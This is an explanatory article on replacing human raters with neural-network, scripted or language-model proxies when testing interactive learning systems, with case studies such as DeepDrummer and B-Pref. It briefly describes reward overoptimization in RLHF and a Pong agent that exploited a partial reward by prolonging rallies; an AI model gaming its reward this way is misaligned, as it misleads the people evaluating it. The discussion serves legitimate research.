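# Neural-Network Proxies for Human Raters in Testing Interactive Learning Systems

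## Why a model is put in the place of a human rater

An interactive learning system is a program that learns from a person's reactions while it runs. Examples include a music tool that adapts to a listener's likes and dislikes and a game-playing agent that learns which of its moves a viewer prefers. Developers have to test such systems and choose their settings, but every test run takes up a person's time and patience. Many developers therefore build a rater proxy, a model that supplies the ratings in the person's place. The system under test receives these ratings through the usual channel and processes them as it would a person's. The proxy may be a neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers that training fits to examples, or it may be a large language model with written instructions or a short hand-written rule.

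### The feedback loop

Imagine a program that designs wallpaper for one customer, Ines. It works in a loop:

1. The program generates many patterns, scores each with its current estimate of her taste, and shows her one of the best.
2. Ines presses "like" or "dislike".
3. The program adjusts its estimate to fit the new rating along with the earlier ones.
4. It generates and scores patterns again with the adjusted estimate, so her last answer affects what she sees next.

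The estimate is the program's internal model of the rater's taste, which the program learns from the ratings. This model starts out blank for every new customer.

Real systems have the same structure. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. The agent adjusts its behaviour to raise the score it gets from a separate network, the reward predictor. Software cuts this behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and sends pairs of them to a person, who picks the better clip. The reward predictor then adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far. These three processes run at the same time. The choice of clips also depends on the current state of learning, because the software keeps several reward predictors and favours the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

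### What recorded ratings leave out

In ordinary machine learning, a developer sets aside part of a dataset and scores each version of a program on those same examples. In the wallpaper loop, the examples change depending on which version the developer tests.

Suppose the developer has saved 80 patterns with Ines's ratings and now wants to try a higher learning rate, the number that sets how far each rating moves the internal preference model. The system starts with a blank model, m₀, and uses Ines's rating y₁ of the first pattern x₁ to update it to m₁. This update depends on the learning rate, so the new version arrives at a different m₁ and generates a different second pattern, x₂, from it. By the tenth rating, the old version may be refining stripes while the new one has moved on to flowers, for which the saved file has no ratings.

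Christiano and colleagues saw a related failure when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept rallies going endlessly. The reward predictor had learned only part of what counts as good play from the early comparisons, and the agent maximised that part. A scripted rule supplied the comparisons, so human carelessness cannot explain the result. Although this experiment involved learning from a fixed set of ratings rather than testing on one, the failure has the same cause, which is that the system's behaviour moves away from the rated behaviour.

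*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) examines how programs that suggest films or products in a chat are tested. In more than 80% of cases in ReDial, a dataset of recorded dialogues, the answer key holds a single item. A system that suggests a different film the user would like gets no credit, so the test can understate its quality. Some keys also repeat items already mentioned in the conversation, which can overstate it. Because the error can go either way, a developer cannot simply correct for it. Logs from a running product cannot show the effect of a planned change, because they cover only the version that was running when users produced them, as Balog and Zhai (2025) point out in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*.

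Recorded data are still useful. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of systems that find insights in tables, contrasts static protocols, which fix all inputs in advance, with user-simulation protocols, which generate inputs in response to what the system does. Static protocols are tightly controlled and exactly repeatable. They can show whether a network can learn Ines's taste from 80 given examples, but not whether the program would have found those examples itself.

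### What it costs to ask people

The obvious alternative is to run every test with Ines herself. Most of the difficulty comes from hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before learning starts, such as the learning rate, the size of the network or the number of ratings between updates. Say the developer wants to compare 50 combinations. Chance plays a part in each run, since the network starts from random numbers and the candidate patterns are random too, so each combination needs several runs, say five. At 80 ratings per run, the total is

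50 settings × 5 repeats × 80 ratings = 20,000 ratings.

Neither 50 settings nor five repeats is excessive. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 200 policies for most combinations of an algorithm and a dataset. They found that tuning often changes which algorithm comes out ahead. For example, the algorithm IQL overtook another, BCQ, once both had well-chosen settings. Their systems learn from fixed data with no person involved, so the study has no bearing on human ratings, but it shows the risk of comparing methods on default settings. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used ten runs per result in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for systems that learn from preferences. Trying more settings shows how good a method can be, but each setting must be repeated to show how much of its score was luck. With too few repeats,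 a developer may pick the luckiest setting.

The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 20,000 ratings would take 17 to 28 hours without a break. Sounds take longer to rate. The 80 ratings behind the example come from DeepDrummer, a drum-loop generator by Alain, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020), and took a listener about ten minutes, so 250 such runs would take almost 42 hours. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per experiment, and this shows in their graphs, where each curve for human feedback is a single run, while the curves for artificial feedback average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games.

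Replacing people with a model saves the most money when raters have to read. A click on a wallpaper pattern should cost much less than a comparison of two long answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on training language models, Lambert estimates that one preference judgement costs about $1 or more from a person, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent from a strong language model. At those prices, 20,000 ratings would cost about $20,000 to more than $200,000 with people and less than $200 with a model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on human feedback, paid $6 per 1,000 model judgements and estimated that people would have cost 50 times as much.

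Collecting human ratings takes time, and spending more money does not remove that limit. Within one run, the ratings must be collected in sequence because each proposal depends on the previous update. At commercial scale, according to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and teams book scarce experts weeks ahead. A team that reviews each batch before choosing its next settings therefore gets only a few attempts.

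### Fatigue

People also rate differently as they work. This is an old problem in interactive evolution, where a program breeds images or designs by varying the ones a person selects. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) notes that people tire after judging relatively few generations. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, report that people give less feedback over time and that less of it is positive. Some of the studies in the survey also found that people gave more praise when they saw the agent improving.

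Fatigue makes testing more expensive and also biases the ratings. If Ines tests 50 settings in a row, she will be more tired and probably harsher when she rates the last one than when she rated the first. Shuffling the order spreads this effect evenly across the settings but doesn't restore her attention. Using 50 customers tires each of them less, but differences in taste then mix with differences between settings, and the developer needs even more runs to tell the two apart.

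*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a partial remedy, in which a design tool's internal model of the designer's preferences makes the selections for several generations between human choices. The designer gives up some immediate control, and the model may fit the latest choices too closely or too loosely. This saves the customer work within each run, but the developer still needs human choices for 250 runs.

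### Two models that share a name

So the developer trains a network to predict Ines's old ratings and uses its output in place of her "like" or "dislike". The test now contains two models of her taste. The rater proxy is trained before the test begins and normally stays fixed. The program's internal preference model starts blank in every run, learns only from the proxy's ratings, and changes after each one. Suppose the internal model gives a striped pattern a 90% chance of a "like" and the proxy returns "dislike". The program then learns from its mistake. If one network filled both roles, its predictions would always match the ratings, and the test couldn't show whether the program learns.

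The literature uses "proxy" in more than one sense. Alain and colleagues use it both for the network inside DeepDrummer that learns the listener's taste and for the network that replaced the listener during tuning. The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a language model into a helpful assistant. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to raise a numerical score. In RLHF, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that learns from these comparisons to score outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score only approximates human judgement, and optimizing for it too strongly leads to overoptimization, where the score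 keeps rising while people judge the answers to be worse.

Balog and Zhai call this reward model "essentially a user simulator", which fairly describes what it has learned, but its role in the experiment matters more to a reader. In RLHF, the system learns the reward model from the ratings, so it is an internal preference model. The same kind of network becomes a rater proxy if a developer trains it beforehand and uses it to answer the comparisons that people would otherwise answer. Dubois and colleagues name the two separately, with "simulated annotators" giving the preferences and a "surrogate reward model" learning from them.

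Two other kinds of rater proxy are the scripted rater and the simulated user. A scripted rater follows a hand-written scoring rule, often with deliberate errors added. The Pong experiment replaced people with a rule that picked whichever clip earned more points. A simulated user gives ratings and also writes messages or takes actions. For example, it might play a customer who tells the program to "try something calmer".

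### Three uses

Developers use rater proxies for three purposes, and how accurate the proxy must be depends on the purpose.

Testing the loop is the least demanding use of an artificial rater. A scripted rater that likes every blue pattern is enough. If the program still proposes mostly red patterns after 80 ratings, something is wrong with its code or settings, whatever Ines prefers. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi consider artificial raters useful at this early stage because they save time, but warn that results with people may differ.

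Choosing settings or methods demands more of the proxy, which must rank the candidates correctly even if it is too generous or too strict overall. Dubois and colleagues say their simulator is meant for analysing algorithms and hyperparameters and transferring the findings to work with human data, not for producing a good model from simulated data. Lee and colleagues similarly used artificial teachers because evaluating candidate algorithms with real ones would be too slow. Once the choice is made, the proxy is no longer used, and the chosen system learns from people.

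When developers train a system that they will deploy, the proxy's mistakes go into the product. In *GUIDE* (2024), a network learns to imitate a human trainer's feedback and continues the training when the trainer is not there. Many developers of language models now similarly replace part of their human preference data with a model's judgements. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant learned from simulated users how to draw out what a person wants, and what it learned carried over to human participants. The participants also answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern that the simulation's simple model of impatience had not been designed to capture.

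### Which conclusions hold for people

A proxy that closely resembles people may not lead to the right decisions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore separates tests of fidelity to real users from tests of usefulness for evaluation. The agreement rate measures fidelity. It is the share of items on which a proxy gives the same rating as a person, or as most people in a group. Ranking agreement is closer to a test of usefulness, since it measures how closely the proxy's ordering of systems or settings matches the ordering people give. A developer choosing a learning rate needs to know the ranking agreement but often has figures only for the agreement rate.

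Repeating a test many times averages out a proxy's noise but not its bias. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy with little bias, and data from models as biased with little noise. If the wallpaper proxy overrates stripes, all 250 runs will favour the settings that reach stripes quickly, and the consistent result will look like strong evidence. An imperfect proxy can still be useful, however. Balog and Zhai cite the testing of search engines, where human relevance judgements are almost always incomplete but the systems' ranking tends to change little as a result.

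Conclusions reached with a proxy therefore may or may not hold when people give the ratings, depending on the use. A crash in the update code is a fault whether a person or a proxy gave the rating. A claim that one learning rate beats another, or that customers will like what the finished program designs, depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed across the things being compared.

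## How a rater proxy is built and connected

To build a rater proxy, a developer decides which human answer to imitate, collects examples of it, trains or prompts a model, and writes a rule that turns the model's output into a click or a choice. Most developers then add some human-like error, freeze the model, and connect it at the point where the system would otherwise receive the person's answer. Each of these decisions affects where the proxy makes errors.

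### The question and the examples

The proxy must give the same kind of rating that the system collects from people. In DeepDrummer, that rating is "like" or "dislike". An early version played two drum loops and had users choose the better one, but Alain and colleagues found that listeners tended to forget the first loop by the end of the second. A test with a proxy would have missed this problem, because a network has both recordings available in full when it compares them. Developers therefore need to test the choice of question with people, even if a proxy supplies all the later ratings.

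A proxy for one person can be trained on that person's old ratings, such as Ines's ratings of the 80 patterns she has already judged. A proxy for customers in general needs ratings from many people. Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, hired about 100 raters to provide training data for a proxy to use with a program that draws pictures on request. A rater typed a short description, saw 16 images in four columns, and picked the column with the best image. Each session lasted five rounds, and the raters completed more than 7,000 sessions.

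The images came from a program that chose at random among its candidate proposals. This is sensible because the proxy will later rate an untuned system's output, including a lot of bad work. Ratings saved from a tuned version cover few bad items, so a network trained on them has little basis for rating bad work.

### Four designs

**A network trained on rated items** is the most direct design. Alain and colleagues trained theirs on a large collection of music or on loops they had labelled themselves. Music collections are easy to get, but they contain no "dislikes", so developers have to find bad examples elsewhere.

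Nabati and colleagues' network starts from CLIP, a pretrained network that turns images and text into lists of numbers. Small networks, one for each type of user, adjust these lists, and the score measures how well the image's adjusted list matches the description's. The program infers the types by alternating between estimating which type best explains a set of choices and refitting the networks to those estimates. Accuracy levelled off at around 16 types, and even a moderate number of types gave about 70% accuracy on the human ratings.

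**A scripted rater** needs no human data because the developer writes the rule that sets its preferences. In B-Pref, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the preferences come from the reward that a robot simulator already calculates, for example for walking well. The developer therefore knows the right answer to every question and can measure exactly how much the system learned. Lee and colleagues do this by dividing the reward of a robot trained on preferences by the reward of one trained directly on the simulator's reward. However, the rule doesn't represent any real person's taste. Balog and Zhai describe rule-based simulators as easy to understand and adjust, but too rigid for subtler behaviour.

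**A prompted language model** needs instructions instead of training. The developer describes the rater and the criterion, adds the items to rate, and asks for an answer in a fixed format. The description can include human failings. For example, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a prompt describing a typical user who makes occasional mistakes and minimizes effort. To imitate disagreement between people, a developer can draw each answer from a pool of models or prompts, as Dubois and colleagues did in AlpacaFarm.

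A pool of models is less varied than a crowd of the same size. Suppose that n raters make errors of equal variance σ², and that any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The error variance of their average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging three independent raters reduces the error variance to a third of σ², the variance for a single rater. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At ρ = 0.78, averaging three models still leaves 85% of the variance, and adding more models cannot bring it below 78%. Ratings of taste may correlate less than forecasts do, but using models from three companies does not guarantee three independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models with the same developer, the same architecture or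 a similar size, and also between more accurate models.

**A language model fine-tuned on real users' messages** imitates how people write to a system. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) started from 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model summarized what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. The researchers then trained a network to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to predict an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's last reply. They kept all of a user's conversations in the same split of the data, so the test measured how well the network imitated users it had not seen in training.

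Training from a raw pretrained network worked better than training from a finished assistant, probably because developers train assistants to write thoroughly and tidily, which users seldom do. The fine-tuned model scored 95% on a measure of how varied its opening messages were, compared with 94% for real users and 74% for a prompted GPT-4o. Fine-tuned models can still differ from real users in conversation length. In the same collection of conversations, *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) counted 4.3 turns per conversation for real users, 3.6 for a plainly fine-tuned model, and 7.9 for a model prompted with a persona and a goal. Naous and colleagues point out that real users typically leave without explicit feedback. This kind of model also gives no ratings by itself, so a developer who needs a "like" or "dislike" has to add a part that produces one.

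### From scores to answers

A trained network usually outputs a score s(x) for an item x, while the system under test expects a click. The simplest conversion is a threshold θ:

"like" if s(x) ≥ θ, otherwise "dislike".

If Ines liked 24 of her 80 saved patterns, the developer can set θ so that 30% of those patterns pass, which makes the proxy about as generous as she was. The rule always gives the same answer to the same pattern, and it treats a pattern that barely passes like one that passes easily. A smoother rule leaves the answer partly to chance:

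P("like") = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s(x) − θ))).

For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry rule, also called the Boltzmann rule. The probability that the rater picks A over B is

P(A over B) = e^(βs_A) / (e^(βs_A) + e^(βs_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s_A − s_B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the rater picks either item with equal probability, and as β grows the rater picks the higher-scoring item more reliably. If A scores 1 point higher, the rater picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The smooth "like" rule is the same formula, with θ as the score of an imaginary second item. Nabati and colleagues extend the formula to four columns by dividing each column's exponential term by the sum of all four to get its probability.

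The right value of β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. A developer therefore can't copy β from another project, but can estimate it by asking people the same comparison several times. If they pick A over B in 90% of the repeats and A's score is 1 higher, then β = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2.

### The B-Pref errors on one pair of clips

In 2021, Lee and colleagues built their scripted rater around this rule and added other human failings. The rater compares two clips of a robot in a fixed order of steps:

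1. **Skip.** If even the better clip's total reward is below a threshold, the rater gives no answer.
2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, the rater calls the clips equal.
3. **Choose.** Otherwise the rater applies the Bradley–Terry rule, but a moment k steps before the end counts only γ^k as much as the last one. A discount factor γ below 1 imitates a short-sighted person who mostly remembers how the clip ended.
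4. **Flip.** With probability ε, the rater reports the opposite of its choice.

If clip A earns 6, 3 and 0 over three moments (a total of 9) and clip B earns 0, 3 and 5 (a total of 8), a perfect rater picks A.

In B-Pref, the skip and tie thresholds are each a tenth of the total reward the robot currently gets, on average, over the length of a clip. If that average is 6, both thresholds are 0.6. Clip A's total is well above 0.6 and the two clips' totals differ by 1, so the rater neither skips the pair nor declares a tie.

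With γ = 0.9, the three moments count 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The discounted totals are

A: 6 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.9 + 0 × 1 = 7.56

B: 0 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.9 + 5 × 1 = 7.70.

Clip B is now slightly ahead because its reward comes late. At β = 1, the rater picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.14), or 46.5%. With ε = 0.1, the final chance that the rater answers "A" is 0.9 × 46.5% + 0.1 × 53.5% = 47.2%. The rater's short-sightedness causes most of the distortion here. Without the discount, the final chance would be 68.5%.

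Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time in their experiments to isolate each setting's effect. Their six raters would answer as follows on this pair.

| Rater | Change from the perfect rater | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | none | A every time |
| Noisy choice | β = 1 | A in 73% of cases |
| Mistakes | ε = 0.1 | A in 90% of cases |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | B every time |
| Skipping | skip threshold of 0.6 | A every time |
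| Tying | tie threshold of 0.6 | A every time |

The last row changes as the robot improves. Once it earns 12 on average over a clip's length, the threshold is 1.2 and the same pair becomes a tie.

The learning methods of 2021 often did badly with the two raters that gave wrong answers, the noisy one and the one that made mistakes. On a hard task, walking on four legs, the raters that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the perfect rater. A proxy that must always choose can therefore misrepresent a system whose real users may answer "neither".

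### Errors with a pattern

The flip probability ε is the same for every pair, however similar the clips are. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) replaced ε with a function N(A, B), so that the chance of a wrong answer depends on the two clips. In one version, the rater mixes up clips that look alike. In another, the wrong answers fall on the pairs where the system's internal preference model makes its least certain predictions.

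Li and colleagues tested RIME, a learning method that tries to detect and correct wrong ratings. At an overall error rate of 10%, the robots' final scores were lower under patterned errors than under uniform flips in 83% of the comparisons. But on a walking task with 40% wrong answers, the average final score was higher when the errors fell on similar clips (360) than when they fell anywhere (120), because confusing two similar clips does little harm. Each average comes from five runs whose scores varied widely, so small differences in these results deserve little weight.

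The same researchers prompted vision-language models to act as raters. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was wrong in 45.8% of comparisons on a pole-balancing task, close to the 50% expected from chance. The system still learned, reaching a score of −201, where zero would be ideal. With the same share of answers flipped uniformly at random, it failed completely, scoring −2,237. Most of the model's errors were in comparisons of nearly identical images. A larger model with a 7% error rate showed no such advantage over uniform flips, though that comparison rests on a single run. Error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a proxy will be.

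Human errors also follow a pattern and can be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets in which the same annotators had rated identical or similar items. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another saw two wordings of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and rated one 100 for harm and the other 0.

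In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

Random flips cannot reproduce such a reversal, except by chance in a small sample. If a share p of answers favours A, then after flips with probability ε the share is p′, where

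p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If each rating is flipped with probability ε = 0.1, a 60% majority shrinks to 58%. It remains a majority for any ε below 0.5, and collecting more ratings makes it easier to detect. Now suppose that 60% of careful answers would be "harmful", but raters mistakenly answer "harmless" in a fifth of those cases and never make the opposite mistake. Only 48% of the ratings are then "harmful", so the majority verdict changes, and collecting more ratings makes the wrong verdict look more certain. A developer who tests with random flips will wrongly conclude that a larger sample corrects for human error.

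The evidence is limited because it concerns judgements of harm, which people may be less sure about than judgements of wallpaper. The correlation between annotators' inconsistency and their leniency also does not show that inconsistency causes leniency. Random answering could explain part of the gap, because random numbers from 0 to 100 average 50 and would lower the ratings of very harmful prompts. It is a weaker explanation for why inconsistency varied with the content and wording of the items.

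Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer error model, with separate terms for each annotator and item, could in principle fit such patterns. They object that it would still treat answers with no preference behind them, which should be left out, the same way as answers that depend on the wording, which still carry some information. Someone building a proxy can therefore show people some items twice, once in different words, and record which way the second answer moves. Ghafouri and colleagues expect even a small set of repeated items to be informative.

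### Freezing the proxy, and what that leaves out

Once the proxy's answers look right, the developer fixes the network's weights, or the exact version of the language model and its prompt, for all 250 runs so that every setting is tested with the same rater. The answers can still vary randomly.

The developer then connects the proxy so that its output replaces Ines's click. The proxy should receive only what she would see, which is the finished pattern without the program's prediction of her answer.

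A person's answer depends on more than the item on the screen. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define a simulated user's action as a function of the task, the system, the user and the history of the interaction. A frozen network that scores one pattern at a time receives no interaction history and often no information about the user.

The proxy therefore does not compare a pattern with earlier ones. Alain and colleagues noticed that new users may like a mediocre loop because it is better than what they have heard so far. A developer could imitate this with a threshold that moves halfway from its usual value towards the average score of recent patterns. If the usual threshold is 0.5 and early patterns average 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.35 and a pattern that scores 0.4 gets a "like". Later, when recent patterns average 0.7, the threshold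 is 0.6 and the same pattern gets a "dislike". With such a rater, the share of "likes" can stay flat while the patterns get better. Developers can only guess how far the threshold should move until somebody measures the effect in people.

Taste can also change during a session. Alain and colleagues recognized that listeners might like 20% of loops at the start and 35% at the end even if the program learned nothing, so they had people rate new loops from the untrained and trained networks, mixed in random order. A simple before-and-after comparison is enough with a frozen proxy, because its taste never changes, but with people it can show progress the system did not make.

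The proxy also does not get tired. Alain and colleagues stopped at 80 training ratings partly because they feared that tired listeners would rate less carefully. Collecting 1,000 ratings from a proxy takes almost no effort, so a search for good settings may favour a system that learns so slowly that it would exhaust a real customer. Limiting each run to the number of ratings a person would give prevents this, though it does not imitate the decline in a person's attention during the run.

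Training one network on everybody's ratings erases the differences between people. If half the customers like only stripes and half like only flowers, the network gives each pattern a 50% chance of a "like", which describes none of them. A system tested on this average customer never has to learn an individual's preferences. Nabati and colleagues' user types address this problem, but their model still assumes that choices reflect preference alone. They acknowledge that an image's position and earlier interactions can also influence real users.

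### Keeping the proxy apart from the internal preference model

The proxy and the internal preference model have to be separate networks, as the first section explained. They should also differ in what they learn from and how they work. Suppose both judge wallpaper only by its colours, while Ines also cares about symmetry. The internal model can then match the proxy perfectly in the test, so 80 ratings seem to be enough, but the program would never learn Ines's preference for symmetry.

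Scientists who reconstruct hidden objects from measurements call this mistake an inverse crime. *The inverse crime*, a 2004 paper, describes it as using the same, or nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to produce artificial data and to interpret them. This makes the test too easy because both steps share the same simplifications.

Features shared by a proxy and the system it tests can also determine the outcome of a comparison before the test is run. Alain and colleagues tried three ways of feeding sound to DeepDrummer's internal preference model. The best, a compact summary of the sound's spectrum, gave good results sooner than the raw waveform did. If a proxy had used the same summary, it would have ignored everything the summary leaves out, so the extra detail in the raw waveform could not have helped the preference model. Alain and colleagues do not report which features or layers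 their proxy had.

Training a proxy on different ratings is not enough to separate it from the system's internal preference model if both start from the same pretrained network. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined reward models that picked the best of several texts. Other reward models from the same pretraining run also overestimated the chosen text, while models from other pretraining runs agreed with the choice much less often. A proxy that shares its pretrained network with the internal preference model is therefore likely to rate the system's mistakes favorably.

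Language models show a similar effect when they judge a model trained on their own text or a related model's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on texts by either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 and had both large models judge the small models' answers. For each small model, they compared the win rate from the judge that had written its training texts with the mean of the two judges' win rates. Averaged over both judges and two sets of test questions, the related judge's win rate was 24% above that mean for versions of Mistral and 28% above it for versions of Qwen. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so its size depends on the pair of large models. The experiment did not involve rater proxies, but the same favouritism could arise if a developer used one language model both inside the system under test and as its rater.

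Shared data are the easiest fault to avoid. If the developer uses Ines's 80 old ratings to train both the proxy and the program's internal model before the test, the program starts with some of the information that determines the proxy's ratings. The developer can split the ratings between the two or, better, collect the proxy's examples from other sessions. Using different features and pretraining for the two networks is harder, because with only 80 ratings, the network that works best as an internal model may also be the best available proxy, and a deliberately different one may imitate Ines less well. The developer can run the test with two proxies of different design to see whether the winning setting depends on the design.

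## Case reports: music, shapes and interfaces

The developers of DeepDrummer, the drum-loop generator, tuned it using a neural network in place of a human listener, then tested the finished program on 25 people. Developers of drawing programs and keyboards have used artificial users in similar ways, but not all of them also tested their systems with people.

### How DeepDrummer finds a loop

A loop in DeepDrummer is a grid of 16 time steps and four drum sounds, which the program draws from a library of 340. Each of the 64 cells is on or off, so each choice of four sounds allows 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 18 quintillion. The program fills the first grid at random, with no built-in rules about rhythm. Only the critic, DeepDrummer's internal preference model, learns. It is a network with 291,000 adjustable numbers that takes the sound of a loop and estimates the probability that the listener will like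 it. Alain and colleagues kept it small because small networks are easier to train on few ratings.

The program uses the critic to search for good loops. It makes small random changes to the current loop x to get a new loop x′, and moves to x′ with probability

min(1, f(x′) / f(x)),

where f is the critic's estimate. If the current loop scores 0.4, the program always accepts a change that raises the score to 0.6, and accepts a change that lowers it to 0.2 half the time. After many steps, the chance of ending on any particular loop is proportional to its score. Accepting only improvements would be quicker, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre loop, and the listener would hear less variety.

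The listener hears the result, two seconds of drums played four times, and the critic trains on the rating. Alain and colleagues also tried training a fresh critic after every rating, but this method needed more ratings to learn. Their explanation is that the program plays loops the current critic predicts the listener will like, so a "dislike" corrects a mistake that this critic makes and a fresh one may not.

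### Tuning without a listener

Alain and colleagues had labelled many loops during their own test runs. They used this fixed collection to check critic designs, but did not assume that good predictions on it guaranteed good performance in the interactive program.

The researchers therefore ran the whole program on their proxy's answers and tuned the settings with Orion, a tool that searches for good hyperparameters by running many trials. They then went through the rating process themselves many times to validate the settings Orion had selected. They acknowledge that the proxy lacked a person's rich musical taste, but found it usable for this purpose.

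They describe the proxy briefly in an appendix, without any measurements. They do not report how often the proxy agreed with a person, how many combinations Orion tried, or how the runners-up performed.

By rating the results themselves, the researchers could have found that a winning setting failed with people, but they could not have found a better setting that the proxy had ranked low unless they tried some of those settings too. If the proxy had learned from the researchers' own labels rather than from a music collection, the check was also less independent than it looks, because settings that suited their taste would have scored well with both the proxy and the researchers.

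### The test with 25 people

The 25 online volunteers were a more independent check. Each first gave 80 ratings, which trained a new critic. They then rated a blind mix of 60 new loops, 30 chosen with the untrained critic and 30 with the trained one. For these loops, the search continued until it found one that the critic scored at 0.95 or more.

The volunteers liked 37% of the loops from the untrained critics and about 54% from the trained critics. Eighteen of the 25 liked more of the trained critic's loops, nine of them by more than 20 percentage points. With 30 ratings for each version of the critic, a listener whose critic had learned nothing would show a gain that large about one time in twenty, so chance would produce about one such listener among the 25.

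Alain and colleagues describe two groups of nearly equal size, one with a clear improvement and one with little or none. Tuning with a single proxy could not have revealed this split.

The study shows that DeepDrummer can learn something about many people's taste in ten minutes. But the trained and untrained critics had the same settings, and nobody rated loops from a version with default or hand-picked settings, so we don't know how much of the 17-point gain came from tuning on the proxy.

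The task may also have been easy for a proxy. The researchers deliberately included some unpleasant sounds in the library, so a critic could improve by learning to avoid them. The five loops with the lowest average scores across all the trained critics were busy and full of high-frequency noise, while the five with the highest had a clear rhythm and used the drums conventionally. Listeners evidently shared part of their taste, and a network trained on ordinary music could plausibly have learned that part. A wallpaper proxy could learn less of Ines's taste this way if she has little taste in common with other people.

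### Networks that select images

*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) applied interactive evolution to images, textures and animations. Users selected their favourites, and the program produced new images by randomly changing the formulas behind existing ones.

Selecting images in each generation required constant attention from the user. In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) tried to automate the selection with a neural network that had learned the user's preferences, and compared five network architectures. *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, by Norton, Heath and Ventura, reports that the network received every pixel and that the images the user had selected in each generation served as positive examples. The network had little success, which Baluja and his co-authors attributed to the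 large input and the small number of examples. Even a colour image of 50 by 50 pixels consists of 7,500 numbers, while a patient user might make a few hundred choices.

One remedy is to give the network fewer inputs. Norton and colleagues built DARCI, a program that alters pictures to fit adjectives such as "gloomy". Its networks receive 102 measurements of an image's colour, light, texture and shape instead of its pixels. DeepDrummer uses a compact summary of the sound for the same reason.

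*Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (2020) returned to modelling one person's taste, using newer image-recognition networks trained on an artist's past ratings. It also notes that psychological research suggests people's experience of art depends partly on things outside the work. Even a better network would have no information about these if it received only the image.

Baluja and his co-authors wanted their network to relieve the user, not to test a program. If it selects badly, the user can see that the final images are bad. A tuning proxy's mistakes are harder to notice. For example, after a proxy has helped to choose DeepDrummer's settings, the critic learns from real listeners and may do reasonably well even if other settings would have been much better.

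### A scripted user that wants a square

In *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, Hornby and Bongard (2012) used a stand-in for the human user to compare versions of a program. The program shows a grid of up to 15 drawings, each made of four connected lines, and the user selects the best ones. In the basic version, these become the parents of the next grid.

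Hornby and Bongard call their improved version The Approximate User, or TAU. Despite its name, TAU is the system under test, not a rater proxy. Its preference model consists of three small networks that learn from the user's selections. Before showing each new grid, TAU breeds drawings for 25 generations, using only this model to evaluate them. One variant of the model predicts which of two drawings the user prefers, and another predicts a score for each drawing.

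The artificial user was a script whose goal, unknown to TAU, was a perfect square. It scored each drawing by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Gap:** 1 minus the distance between the two loose ends, divided by the total length of the lines.
- **Lengths:** for each line, the smaller of its own length and the average length, divided by the larger. The script multiplies the four results.
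- **Angles:** for each of the three corners, 90 / (90 + the error in degrees), where the error is the difference from a right-angled turn. The script multiplies these results too.

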